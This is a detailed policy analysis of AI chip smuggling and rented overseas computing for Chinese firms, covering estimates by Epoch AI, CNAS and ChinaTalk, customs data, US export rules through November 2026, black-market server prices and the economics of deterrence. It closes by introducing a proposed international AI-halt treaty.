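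Some buyers import chips themselves through a shell company instead of using dealers. Epoch AI estimated that 82% of smuggled chips pass through dealers, with a range of 57% to 96%. Dividing 118,000 by 0.82 gives a total of about 144,000 chips. Epoch AI's published figure for 2024, which also reflects the diversion method, is 169,000. The hand calculation is lower partly because it leaves out the few very large vendors that pull the average above the midpoint.

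The weak point in this method is the figure for sales per vendor. CNAS found that the news reports implied an average of only about 200 chips a year, at which rate 75 vendors would sell 15,000, about a tenth of the median estimate. CNAS chose a much higher range because reporters had also found single deals of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, and because it suspected that the largest sellers don't advertise. It also noted that reporters are more likely to hear about large orders, which would make the reported deals unrepresentative. Like the diversion estimate, this one therefore depends on how many very large smuggling operations there are.

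CNAS tried to check its result against listings on Chinese online marketplaces. It found 132 listings for restricted products, 57 of them for servers and 75 for single cards. Multiplying these by the average stock that sellers claimed gives about 100,000 GPUs. But stock figures were available only for some listings on one platform, Baidu Tieba, and several sellers may have been offering the same goods. CNAS acknowledged that some listings were probably fake. A Chinese start-up founder told reporters in 2024 that China had more than 100,000 H100s, but his figure was also a guess.

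A Financial Times investigation found that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips were sold in China over about three months in 2025, while the US was blocking sales of the H20. Epoch AI estimates that this was about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100e, assuming that 55% were B200s. One seller, Gate of the Era, reportedly accounted for almost $400 million, so Epoch AI raised its upper limit for a single vendor's sales in those months to a rate of 40,000 chips a year. Nvidia told the newspaper there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to PC Gamer's *Financial Times report suggests chip smugglers shifted an alleged $1 billion*, and the newspaper found no sign that Nvidia knew of the sales.

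Some of that $1 billion in hardware may also be part of the Super Micro case. The Financial Times often found Super Micro servers on the black market, and the $510 million batch that prosecutors describe left in April and May of the same year. Epoch AI avoids counting these chips twice by keeping the resale and diversion estimates separate.

The resale method gives a median of about 700,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI averaged simulated results from the two methods, giving more weight to the diversion method because the indictments contain specific quantities. This produced the headline figure of 660,000, with an interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

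Averaging the two methods makes the result look more certain than it is. An extreme draw from one method is usually averaged with an ordinary draw from the other, which narrows the interval. Epoch AI acknowledges that its averaging had this effect and also raised the median. The narrowing would be justified if the two methods made unrelated errors, but both rely on the same reporters' findings. Another approach is to treat the methods as alternatives and draw each value from one or the other at random. If 60% of the draws come from the diversion method, the median falls to roughly 590,000 and the interval widens to about 190,000 to 1.9 million.

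### Checking against customs records

Trade statistics offer a check that does not depend on reporters or prosecutors. A lawful shipment between two countries should appear as an export in one country's records and an import in the other's. Analysts compare the two records, a method they call mirror data. The figures rarely match exactly, partly because import records usually include freight and insurance and export records do not. *China's Customs-BoP Gap Is Not a Customs Problem*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, argues that a persistent gap beyond this small markup is direct evidence that one side is misreporting.

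Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises a September 2026 comparison of Chinese and Malaysian trade records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Freight and insurance costs cannot explain a sixfold difference. Epoch AI calls the pattern "consistent with" more than $3 billion worth of chips being smuggled through Malaysia.

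Smuggling could produce this pattern because a smuggler has reasons to hide servers when they leave Malaysia but fewer when they arrive in China, where a buyer may want clean import papers. The servers that Malaysian officers seized in October 2026, for example, were leaving the country under a false label. If they had reached China and the importer had declared them honestly, they would have added to China's recorded server imports but not to Malaysia's recorded server exports.

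Another possible explanation is that import statistics usually record where goods were made, while export statistics record the last known destination. A server assembled in Malaysia and sold through Hong Kong could therefore appear as an export to Hong Kong in Malaysia's records and as an import from Malaysia in China's. Nobody would have lied to Malaysian customs, but the shipment would still break US law if the server held restricted chips.

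Customs codes do not show whether a server contains an H100, a legal H20 or no AI chip. Heading 8471, in the system of codes that nearly all countries share, covers computers in general, from laptops to AI servers. A narrower code, 8471.50, covers processing units such as servers, and 8473.30 covers computer parts, including graphics cards. Chinese companies could lawfully buy H20 servers until April 2025, so some of the $3.8 billion may have been legal trade. The codes also do not identify the end user, and their accuracy depends on honest declarations.

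At about $35,000 per H100, the price in the Earthmade order, the $3.2 billion gap corresponds to roughly 90,000 H100s. Epoch AI's figures for Super Micro imply a lower price of about $18,000 per H100e, because Blackwell chips provide more computing power per dollar. At that price, the gap corresponds to about 180,000 H100e. Either figure far exceeds the ten small cases on Epoch AI's list combined, so if the gap does come from smuggling, the trade is large even without the two biggest, disputed cases.

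The same figures also come to only 14% to 27% of Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 chips. If that estimate is right, most smuggled chips must have entered China through other countries, under other customs codes or with false declarations on the Chinese side too. That is plausible, since the Super Micro servers allegedly went through Taiwan and Thailand, and servers trucked in from Hong Kong may have been recorded as something else. The trade data cannot confirm whether these other chips exist.

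C4ADS traced $13.4 million of chips that moved through Vietnam, India and Malaysia in 50 shipments between 2023 and 2025. According to Tom's Hardware, one Hong Kong company traded $8.7 million of these chips in one day in March 2025, shortly before the US tightened its controls. Some valuable shipments had no recorded weight or freight cost, or had suspiciously round prices.

The C4ADS total is about 0.4% of the gap that Epoch AI found. This shows how little a search by product name can find, though it is not a detection rate, because the two searches cover different routes. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents mentioned explicitly, and a smuggler who relabels servers as components will not mention them. Its search of Chinese government records, which has the same limitation, found that universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips, hidden inside larger contracts,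 for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

A Blackwell rack found at the Shanghai site linked to Alice Huang is physical evidence for the Malaysian route. Its maker, Gigabyte, said on 30 November 2026 that its serial-number records showed a delivery to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). Gigabyte described the rack as a sample unit and said it had obtained the necessary permits and a promise not to resell to restricted destinations. It asked the customer, which it did not name, for an explanation. The rack shows that a restricted server delivered in Malaysia ended up in China, but it is equivalent to only about 164 H100e, so it is almost no evidence of the scale of smuggling.

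### Leakage rates

The leakage rate, meaning smuggled chips as a share of some total, depends on which total is used. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100e of smuggled chips made up about 3% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, which implies a world total of about 22 million H100e. The same chips made up roughly a third of China's AI computing power. They provided about as much computing power as the American AI company xAI had at the time.

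The next table gives both rates at the low and high ends of Epoch AI's interval. It assumes that China had legally bought or made about 1.2 million H100e, because Epoch AI says the 300,000 H100e in public allegations equals about a quarter of that amount.

| Smuggled chips as a share of | At 290,000 H100e | At 660,000 H100e | At 1.6 million H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| World AI computing | 1.3% | 3% | 7% |
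| All AI computing in China, including smuggled chips | 19% | 35% | 57% |
| China's legal imports and domestic chips | 24% | 55% | 133% |

ChinaTalk's estimates put the smuggled share lower. It estimated 460,000 H100e of legal imports, 904,000 of domestic chips and 452,000 of smuggled chips. The smuggled chips would therefore make up about a quarter of the computing power inside China and 2.3% of a world total of 20 million. If the capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad is added to the Chinese total, the smuggled share of that total falls to 16%.

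ChinaTalk also published a separate estimate based on how much computing China's AI models need, which gave nearly the same total for China, about 2.8 million H100e. This agreement is weak evidence of how much was smuggled, because doubling the smuggled amount would raise the total only to about 3.3 million, well within ChinaTalk's own interval of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

Smuggled chips can make up a large share of China's AI computing power but a small share of the world's, because most AI chips end up outside China. Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Comparing smuggled chips with sales to the countries they passed through would be a better way to judge how well exporters keep track of their goods.

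No reliable total exists for those countries, but Taiwan's statistics allow a rough estimate for Malaysia. Taiwan exported $402 million of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2024 and $1.87 billion in March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. If every month had matched March of the same year, exports over the two years would total about $27 billion, and the $3.2 billion gap in the trade records would be about 12% of that. The true share could be well above or below this. March 2025 may have been unusually busy because buyers were rushing to beat the Diffusion Framework, and Malaysia also imports servers from other countries.

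Estimated diversion rates for individual suspects are far higher and even less certain. Prosecutors' figures imply that between 20% and 100% of Company-1's purchases from Super Micro went to China. For Megaspeed, the gap between its imports and Nvidia's count is consistent with diversion of anywhere from none to about 37%. Both companies would look very different from an ordinary Malaysian data centre, so a national average can't show that a few buyers may have diverted most of what they received.

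Smuggled chips' share of the world's new AI computing power will probably fall even if smuggling continues at the same rate. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If that growth continued and smugglers kept delivering 480,000 H100e a year, as Epoch AI estimates for 2025, their share of new supply would shrink by 60% each year. Their share of China's new computing power would depend on how many chips China makes and can buy legally.

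## How much Nvidia computing do Chinese firms rent abroad?

A Chinese company that rents servers in Malaysia or Indonesia can train or run its models there and copy the results home. This looked lawful until November 2026, and National Law Review questions why anyone would have diverted chips into China when they could apparently sell computing to China legally. Counts of smuggled chips exclude this rented capacity, which ChinaTalk estimated at about a million H100 equivalents, more than twice its estimate for smuggling.

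### Racks in Indonesia, hard drives to Malaysia

The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Indosat, an Indonesian telecoms company, had bought 32 GB200 racks from the server maker Aivres for use by INF Tech, an AI start-up in Shanghai. At 72 Blackwell chips a rack, that is about 2,300 chips, with the computing power of about 5,200 H100s. The US did not yet require a licence to export the chips to Indonesia, and INF Tech formally bought a service rather than hardware.

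Reports conflict on whether the racks stayed in Indonesia. If they did, INF Tech was a tenant and the deal counts as rented computing. If not, the chips may count as smuggled. ChinaTalk lists INF Tech among the rented clusters and treats the number of chips as confirmed, but confirmation of the purchase does not establish where the chips are. None of the six US criminal cases described earlier concerns this deal.

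In the other arrangement, Chinese firms carry their training data to the rented servers. In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that engineers from a Chinese AI company had taken hard drives of training data to Malaysia, planning to train a model on rented Nvidia servers and bring it home. Flying with the drives can be faster than sending the data online, since 100 terabytes takes about nine days to send over a one-gigabit line. The finished model is much smaller, and one with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would fit on a single drive.

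The trip is also evidence of how useful rented chips are. In a training run, the chips exchange data mostly with one another inside the data centre, and the engineers only have to start the run and watch it. It is therefore doubtful that latency, the delay before a distant computer responds, keeps Chinese firms from using rented chips for large-scale training, as ChinaTalk thinks it probably does. A reader who commented on the article made a similar objection and suggested that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad were the bigger obstacle. If so, companies that cannot export their data would have a reason to pay smugglers' prices.

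### What Alibaba's unit ordered from Megaspeed

The most detailed view of this business comes from records of $13.3 billion in Megaspeed contracts, which Reuters reviewed. Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's Singapore unit, is the customer in some of the largest contracts, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026). The Straits Times' companion list of contracts, *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026), gives quantities. The last column below is converted from those quantities and does not come from Reuters.

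| Entry listed among the Alibaba deals | Value | Quantity | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refundable deposit, March 2025 | $2.12 billion | 615 systems | about 101,000 |
| Refundable deposit, March 2025 | $1.52 billion | 440 Blackwell systems | about 72,000 |
| Supplementary agreement, delivery by 28 February 2026 | $1.1 billion | 44,820 petaflops | about 41,000 |
| Computing agreement | $445 million | 2,248 modules | about 18,000 |

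The records do not define a "system", but the prices are those of a 72-chip rack, not an eight-chip server. Both deposits work out at about $3.45 million a unit. Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, ordered 249 of Nvidia's GB300 units from Aivres for $804 million, or $3.2 million each, plus $136 million of components.

That makes the deposits roughly equal to the cost of the hardware. Alibaba's unit seems to have advanced most of the money for racks that Megaspeed would buy and operate, in return for computing until March 2028. Reuters had reported earlier that Apex made about $4.2 billion in advance payments to Megaspeed and other companies, so much of this money was probably paid. If Megaspeed's earlier contracts worked the same way, customers' deposits would explain how it bought so much with hardly any capital of its own.

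Some machines seem to appear twice, once when Megaspeed bought them and again when it rented them out. Speedmatrix ordered 2,248 servers with H200 chips from Aivres for $547 million, and the Alibaba agreement covers the same number of modules. The supplementary agreement's 44,820 petaflops work out to exactly 180 for each of the 249 GB300 racks, about the speed of such a rack in 16-bit arithmetic. The largest Aivres orders on the Reuters list add up to only about $2.5 billion of the $13.3 billion total.

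The order for 249 racks may also account for the $800 million of mostly Blackwell hardware that reached Speedmatrix after Nvidia blocked Megaspeed in June 2025. The order dates from July 2025, and its value, chips and delivery date are consistent with that hardware. If this is the same order, Aivres accepted it after Nvidia's block, and Megaspeed intended the racks for Alibaba under a rental contract. Neither Aivres nor its Chinese parent, Inspur, answered Reuters' questions. Nvidia said it was completing its checks on Aivres and did not plan to sell to it.

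The leases also suggest that the chips were meant for rental rather than smuggling into China. In May 2025 Megaspeed agreed to lease 96 megawatts of data-centre capacity from YTL, a Malaysian company, for seven years at $897 million, with a $300 million bank guarantee. At about two kilowatts per Blackwell chip, that could run 48,000 chips, or about 109,000 H100e. Servers awaiting shipment to Shenzhen would not need that much power, although the lease does not prove that anyone filled the space.

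If Megaspeed fulfilled all four Alibaba entries in the table, and none of them overlapped, Alibaba was renting about 232,000 H100e from the company. The two entries that match a hardware order total about 59,000. Reuters could not establish which contracts Megaspeed fulfilled, who used the computing, or whether anyone obtained the licences that some deals may have needed. The documents do not show hardware reaching China or Chinese firms logging in remotely. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Alibaba says Apex never diverted restricted chips.

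### ChinaTalk's estimate of a million

ChinaTalk estimated rented computing with a Monte Carlo simulation, like the ones used for the smuggling estimates. It started with clusters that Chinese companies had built or reserved abroad and gave each a range of possible sizes. A cluster in Johor that the American company Oracle runs for ByteDance, TikTok's owner, affects the result most, followed by Tencent's and Alibaba's projects in Southeast Asia. INF Tech's cluster has a narrow range because ChinaTalk considered its chip count known. The simulation then added ranges for American, European and other Asian data centres, based on tender documents and press reports, and scaled up the total to allow for undiscovered arrangements.

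| ChinaTalk's estimate of China's computing | Median, H100e | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.345 million |

On these figures, smuggled chips provide less than a third of the restricted or once-restricted computing that Chinese firms get through smuggling and renting combined. With Epoch AI's higher smuggling estimate of 660,000 H100e, the share rises to about two fifths. The ranges overlap, so Chinese firms could still be getting more computing from smuggled chips than from rented ones.

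ChinaTalk calls the figure for rented computing "the mother of all uncertainties", yet the top of its range is only three times the bottom, compared with seven times for smuggling. The rental range is probably too narrow, because the multiplier for undiscovered arrangements is a guess. ChinaTalk asked all four large American cloud providers what share of their capacity serves Chinese companies, and none would say. It also heard many accounts of Chinese customers asking neoclouds for capacity, but could not tell how many neoclouds agreed.

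ChinaTalk's second estimate, based on demand, does little to settle this. It calculates that China's AI services and training runs need at least 558,000 H100e and assumes that only about 20% of all the chips China has are working at any moment, for a total of 2.8 million. At 30%, the top of ChinaTalk's range, the total would be 1.9 million, and the other three rows of the table would almost cover it without any renting. At 10%, the total would be 5.6 million, which leaves room for several times the estimated amount of rented computing.

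The same chip could also be counted as both smuggled and rented. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate includes part of the gap in Megaspeed's inventory, and ChinaTalk's rented total includes a range for Alibaba's projects in the same region. If a rack in Malaysia was later moved to China, it should count only as smuggled, but individual racks can't be traced in either estimate. ChinaTalk also notes that American customers could presumably use some of the capacity in its rented total.

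### What the rules covered from 2023 to 2025

The October 2023 rule required a licence to send restricted chips to a third country "for an entity" headquartered in China. It did not say whether a data centre that bought chips and rented them to a Chinese company was buying them "for" that company. For nearly twenty years, cloud companies had assumed in their compliance work that computing services were not exports, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). In January 2024 the Biden administration proposed making cloud providers identify their foreign customers, but the proposal never took effect.

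BIS issued one warning, a policy statement on AI training that it published in May 2025 when it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Framework. BIS wrote that supplying chips to a cloud provider that trains AI models for companies headquartered in China raises a red flag that the models may serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. A foreign company that did such training could be added to the Entity List. A seller who asked questions and got convincing answers could still supply the chips. The statement did not cover ordinary commercial use, such as answering customers' queries with an existing model.

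So Indosat's deal, the hard-drive trip and the Alibaba contracts were probably lawful under the rules as most lawyers then read them, provided the hardware stayed where it was and nobody lied to get it.

### The November 2026 rule and the bill in the Senate

BIS now reads the 2023 rule more broadly. According to WilmerHale, the agency says a licence was already required if a Chinese-owned company was the purchaser or used more than half of a data centre's computing. It advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. If INF Tech was the only user of its racks, the sale to Indosat would fall under that reading. Megaspeed's contracts might too, because a customer that pays for the hardware in advance looks much like a purchaser.

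The new rule, in force since 19 November 2026, adds a limit on the amount of computing, equal to about 758 H100s. If a Malaysian data centre with 10,000 H100s rented 4,000 of them to one Chinese company, BIS's reading of the old rule would not cover it, because the share is below half, but the amount would be about five times the new limit. If a site with 500 H100s rented all of them to one Chinese company, it would be under the new limit, but BIS's reading of the old rule would cover it. INF Tech's 32 racks would be nearly seven times the new limit.

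Several of the details close obvious ways around the limit:

- Capacity in separate data centres counts together if they share workloads, and access through an intermediary counts too, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).
- A licence is also necessary if someone else uses the chips to train or supply models for a restricted company, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains.
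- A data centre that will not tell its supplier who its customers are creates a presumption that the supplier knew of a violation.
- American companies' data centres abroad get no exemption, so Oracle would need a licence to keep serving ByteDance from Johor above the limit.

BIS exempts computing used only to rank or recommend products and content, if the supplier reports it. ByteDance's apps depend on recommendations, so the exemption could cover some of its rented capacity, but not chips that also generate text or video.

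How much the rule reduces renting depends on enforcement, on the licences BIS grants case by case, and on whether the rule survives. WilmerHale doubts that BIS has authority for the whole rule without a change in the law. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the text.

The Remote Access Security Act, which BIS had backed to settle the question, would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items in the same way as exports, with licences and penalties. The House of Representatives passed it on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. Four senators, two from each party, had introduced a companion bill the month before, and both versions went to the Senate Banking Committee. The Senate had not passed either when lawmakers began looking for a way to attach the bill and other chip measures to the annual defence bill, as The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional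 push to curb China's access to AI chips* reported in December 2026. If that fails, the bill lapses when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

Nvidia said in July that the measure could have "a material impact on our business". In November CNBC, citing unnamed sources, reported that Nvidia had warned buyers of legal risk if the measure passes, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia warns chip buyers of legal risks tied to China AI access*. CNBC also reported that Nvidia would not, for now, sell to customers that rent more than half of their GPUs to Chinese companies. Reuters could not immediately verify the report. A customer with 10,000 chips could still rent 4,900 of them to Chinese companies under the reported policy, though it would need a licence under the new rule.

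## What makes smuggling grow or shrink?

Since the November 2026 rule made it harder to rent servers abroad, Chinese companies have had more reason to buy smuggled ones, and dealers have been asking much higher prices. Prices are the only sign of the trade that outsiders can follow month by month, but they are hard to interpret because they rise both when fewer servers arrive and when more people want them.

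### What a smuggled server costs

Smuggled chips used to carry a modest markup. In one deal on Epoch AI's list, from about 2024, a broker bought 4,800 chips from the server maker for about $180 million and resold them for $230 million, 28% more. Epoch AI thinks markups of 50% to 100% were also possible. GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China* cites a Financial Times finding that renting a server with eight A100s cost about $6 an hour from Chinese data centres, compared with about $10 in the United States.

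Nvidia began shipping its B300 chip in September 2025, and the price of an eight-chip B300 server gives the best record since then.

| Date | Price in China | In dollars | Multiple of a US price of $500,000 to $550,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 4 million yuan | $0.59 million | 1.2 |
| April 2026 | 7 million yuan | $1.02 million | 1.9 |
| June 2026 | Over 8 million yuan | $1.17 million | 2.1 |
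| About September 2026 | 15 million yuan | $2.2 million | 4.0 |
| Early December 2026 | 22 million yuan | $3.2 million | 5.9 |

The dollar column uses a rate of 6.83 yuan to the dollar. The prices for late 2025 and April come from Pan, Mo and Chen (2026), who spoke to four people in the industry for Reuters, and the June price comes from the Financial Times. The last two prices come from resellers who spoke to the South China Morning Post, as reported in Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China's Grey Market* (2026). That report also cites American listings of $770,000 to $1.2 million, which would lower the last multiple to between 2.7 and 4.2.

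These are mostly asking prices, and the highest deserve some suspicion. Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, reports quotes of up to $3.4 million. But people in the trade warned that many online sellers are middlemen or scammers, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's restricted AI servers advertised for $3 million in China*, and one Shenzhen reseller said B300 servers had long been out of stock. At American rates, $3 million would rent the same server continuously for about six years. Some buyers may pay that much because they can't rent abroad, but probably not many.

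Taiwanese prosecutors say Flying Tiger's operators made about $287,000 on each B300 server they sent to China between January and April 2026. Over those months the gap between the American and Chinese prices grew from roughly $90,000 to $470,000. The front company that deceived the supplier may therefore have kept most of the markup, though nobody has published the prices in its contracts.

### Legal chips and rented chips as substitutes

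Breaking up a smuggling network raises the price of a smuggled server and should reduce the number that arrive. Closing a legal alternative also raises the price but should increase the number, because some buyers who lose their legal source turn to smugglers.

The H20 ban of April 2025 should have been an example of the latter. The Financial Times found $1 billion of smuggled chips on sale over the next three months, but this doesn't prove that smuggling surged. The newspaper had no comparable count from before the ban, and $1 billion is only about a third of the average quarterly total in Epoch AI's estimate for 2025. Other changes could also explain any increase. Dealers began selling the new B200 that spring, and some buyers may have been rushing to beat the Diffusion Framework's deadline.

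The H20 was also an odd substitute for a smuggled Blackwell chip. By Epoch AI's counts, China paid about $82,000 per H100e for H20s, compared with about $23,000 for the smuggled chips that the Financial Times found. Buyers who wanted raw speed therefore already had a reason to use the black market. H20 buyers presumably wanted a legal product with Nvidia's support, as well as the chip's fast memory, which matters a great deal when a model answers queries.

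There is some evidence that legal supply displaces smuggling. Epoch AI reports that demand for black-market chips seemed to fall when Washington lifted the H20 restrictions in July 2025, but it could not tell whether demand recovered after Beijing discouraged H20 imports.

The opening of H200 sales to China in 2026 could have been a much larger test, but very few chips moved at first. Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies asked to ship 3.4 million H200s and comparable AMD chips, and the Commerce Department approved 879,000, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee figures reported in Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). The approved total is nearly twice Epoch AI's median estimate of the number of chips smuggled by the end of 2025. The committee's records list the orders as "not shipped" (Mathur, *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to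 China*, 2026), and the head of BIS told Congress in July that there had been "very few shipments" (FDD, *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers*, 2026). Nvidia then sold perhaps 100,000 chips of this class before it stopped.

Black-market prices kept rising, and Pan and colleagues' sources cited uncertainty over the H200 as one cause. Without deliveries, the chip's approval evidently did little to relieve the shortage.

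Beijing was responsible for much of the difficulty of getting H200s into mainland China. It told customs officers to stop them at the border, according to Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, which cites the Financial Times. If the reported stockpile of H200s in Hong Kong is real, Beijing does more than Washington to keep that model scarce on the mainland. In the longer term, Beijing's policy could shrink the black market by pushing the largest companies towards domestic chips. Freedom Bunker says these companies are moving much of their 2027 budgets to Huawei and two other Chinese suppliers.

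Chinese-made chips do not yet meet demand. Huawei launched its Ascend 950PR in March 2026, but output is limited and large customers were still testing it in mid-2026. The price of a server with eight A100s, a chip from 2020, rose from about 200,000 yuan to as much as 600,000. Few buyers would pay that if they could get enough Huawei chips and run their software on them.

### A forecast for 2026

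Erich Grunewald, who co-wrote the CNAS estimates, forecast that China would acquire computing power equal to about 320,000 B300s in 2026, with a 90% interval from 150,000 to 600,000. He expected legal H200s to provide about 60% of it, Huawei about 25% and smuggling about 10%. If a B300 counts as 2.3 H100s, his forecast implies about 440,000 H200s and smuggled chips equal to about 73,000 H100s, far below Epoch AI's estimate of 480,000 for 2025.

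Most of the H200s he expected did not arrive. If Nvidia delivered about 100,000, that is less than a quarter of his forecast. If his other numbers are unchanged, China's total would equal about 172,000 B300s, near the bottom of his interval, and smuggled chips would make up about 19% of it instead of 10%. If smugglers instead delivered half the amount Epoch AI estimates for 2025, their share would be about 43%.

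His forecast of legal imports looks much more accurate if the chips in Hong Kong count as acquired, though they are of little use while they stay in a warehouse.

### Did enforcement move prices?

Malaysia began requiring export permits in July 2025. Five months later, a B300 server cost only about 17% more in China than in the United States, which suggests that plenty of smuggled servers were getting through despite the rule. There is no B300 price from before the rule to compare with.

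The Super Micro charges of March 2026 more plausibly reduced supply. Pan and colleagues' sources said prices had been climbing since the start of the year and rose sharply once the black market came under pressure, and they linked the scarcity to the prosecution. The servers in that case had already shipped in 2024 and 2025, so the charges probably did so by frightening other traders and making suppliers more careful.

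Demand was growing too. According to Morgan Stanley figures cited by Reuters, Chinese models' share of worldwide AI usage, measured by text processed, rose from 5% to 32% in the year to March 2026. Some Chinese developers reported that usage had grown six- or sevenfold since December. American prices for the same server rose only about 10%, so a worldwide shortage explains little of the price increase in China. Growing Chinese demand might explain much of it.

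The price therefore does not show whether the number of smuggled servers rose or fell. If Chinese buyers spent the same amount on smuggled servers in April as in late 2025, the 75% price rise means they got 43% fewer. If they spent twice as much, they got 14% more.

Seizures are too small to have much direct effect. The 102 servers that Malaysian customs seized in June and October 2026 amount to about 0.4% of a year's trade, by Epoch AI's estimate. Traders told the Financial Times that the investigations in Taiwan and Malaysia had dried up their routes. If so, the investigations reduced smuggling far more than the loss of the servers did. Prices nearly tripled between June and December, but at least part of that rise came before the October seizure.

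The clearest change in prices came after the November rule, when rents inside and outside China moved in opposite directions. B300 rents in China rose by nearly 10% from the middle of the month, according to a reseller. In the United States they fell by 7% from October, to $7.19 per chip per hour. Freedom Bunker also cites a Goldman Sachs note that multi-year rents for some advanced chips had reportedly fallen by 30–40%, with the declines concentrated in Southeast Asia. Higher worldwide demand for AI would have raised rents everywhere. The split is consistent with the rule driving Chinese tenants out of foreign data centres and leaving them to compete for chips at home.

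Nvidia also asked its manufacturing partners to stop sending servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, the New York Post reported. One trader told the newspaper that supplies in China would run out in two or three months. He may be right, but dealers with stock to sell benefit when buyers expect a shortage.

### Is one shipment worth the risk?

Flying Tiger's operators allegedly made $21.2 million on 74 servers. Taiwan is prosecuting them, but American penalties would also apply to such a shipment, so the sum can be compared with the possible fine. Under the Export Control Reform Act, BIS can fine a violator up to twice the value of the transaction. At $550,000 a server, the goods were worth about $41 million, so the largest fine would be about $81 million.

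The chance that a smuggler pays a penalty is a guess. Epoch AI's central assumption is that a quarter of smuggled chips are detected. If half of those cases end in a penalty, the chance is one in eight. Suppose a smuggler who is caught also loses the profit.

| Outcome | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Profit kept | 87.5% × $21.2 million | $18.6 million |
| Fine | 12.5% × $81 million | −$10.2 million |
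| Net | | $8.4 million |

On these assumptions, the shipment is profitable on average. It would lose money on average if the chance of a penalty rose above about 21%, which is the profit divided by the sum of the profit and the fine.

It is harder to put a dollar value on prison time. US law allows up to 20 years for a criminal violation, one eighth of which is two and a half years. The only reported sentence in an American AI chip case was a year and a day, one eighth of which is about six weeks. A defendant who stays in China or disappears, as one of the three in the Super Micro case has, may serve no time. A shell company can also avoid a fine by closing before anyone collects it.

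The next table applies the break-even formula to one server at different dates. It counts the whole gap between the American and Chinese prices as the smuggler's reward, so it overstates the reward for anyone who has to share that gap.

| Date | Price gap | Largest fine | Chance of a penalty needed to remove the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | $90,000 | $1 million | 8% |
| April 2026 | $470,000 | $1.1 million | 30% |
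| December 2026 | $2.7 million | $1.1 million | 71% |

With an American price of $1.2 million, the December figure would be 45%. Either way, a fine that might have deterred a careful smuggler in late 2025 no longer does, although the law has not changed. Smuggling was heavy in 2025 even so, which suggests that smugglers thought their chance of paying the fine was well below 8%, or that they bought for less than the table assumes.

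A tighter ban makes servers harder to get, which raises their price and the reward for evading the ban, unless the chance of being caught rises as well. Enforcement can still work because buyers respond to higher prices. The Insider's *WP*, a Russian summary of a Washington Post report, quotes a Shenzhen trader who says that beyond a certain point demand will become very low, which is bad for his business. Some customers have switched to leasing, and others to older chips or modified gaming cards. Pan and colleagues found that many Chinese technology companies already avoid owning Nvidia hardware directly because they fear American sanctions.

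Some participants in a scheme gain far less than others. The two Super Micro managers charged in Taiwan allegedly received sales bonuses worth less than 1% of Flying Tiger's profit. A small rise in the risk of being caught should matter far more to such employees than to the buyer, and without their help the buyer would have had to pass the supplier's checks honestly.

The November rule may soon test all this, because it left a stock of servers nearby. Thousands of B300s went up for resale after the rule, according to *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026). Goldman Sachs estimated that China-linked work used 0.5 to 0.75 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in Southeast Asia, enough for about 250,000 to 375,000 Blackwell chips. If a tenth of those chips went to China, they would add 57,000 to 85,000 H100e, or 12% to 18% of Epoch AI's estimate for all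 of 2025. The original sellers have already approved the buyers of these machines, so the remaining checks are Malaysia's export permit, the resellers' obligations, and any inspections to count the machines.

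## Would leaky controls still give a country reason to join an AI halt?

American export controls restrict chip sales to China regardless of what China does. Some AI governance researchers want to make the supply conditional instead, so that a country could buy advanced chips only if it stopped training more powerful AI systems and let inspectors verify this. Smuggling to China matters to this proposal because the offer gives countries less reason to join if they can get the chips anyway. How much less depends on how the chips a country could get without joining compare with those it could get as a member.

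### The proposal and its relatives

The fullest version of an AI halt is a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that AI far smarter than people would probably cause human extinction if companies built it with anything like today's methods. The United States and China would lead the coalition, and each would hold a veto. Members would ban training runs above a set size, restrict some AI research, and move every cluster larger than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips into declared facilities that inspectors can enter.

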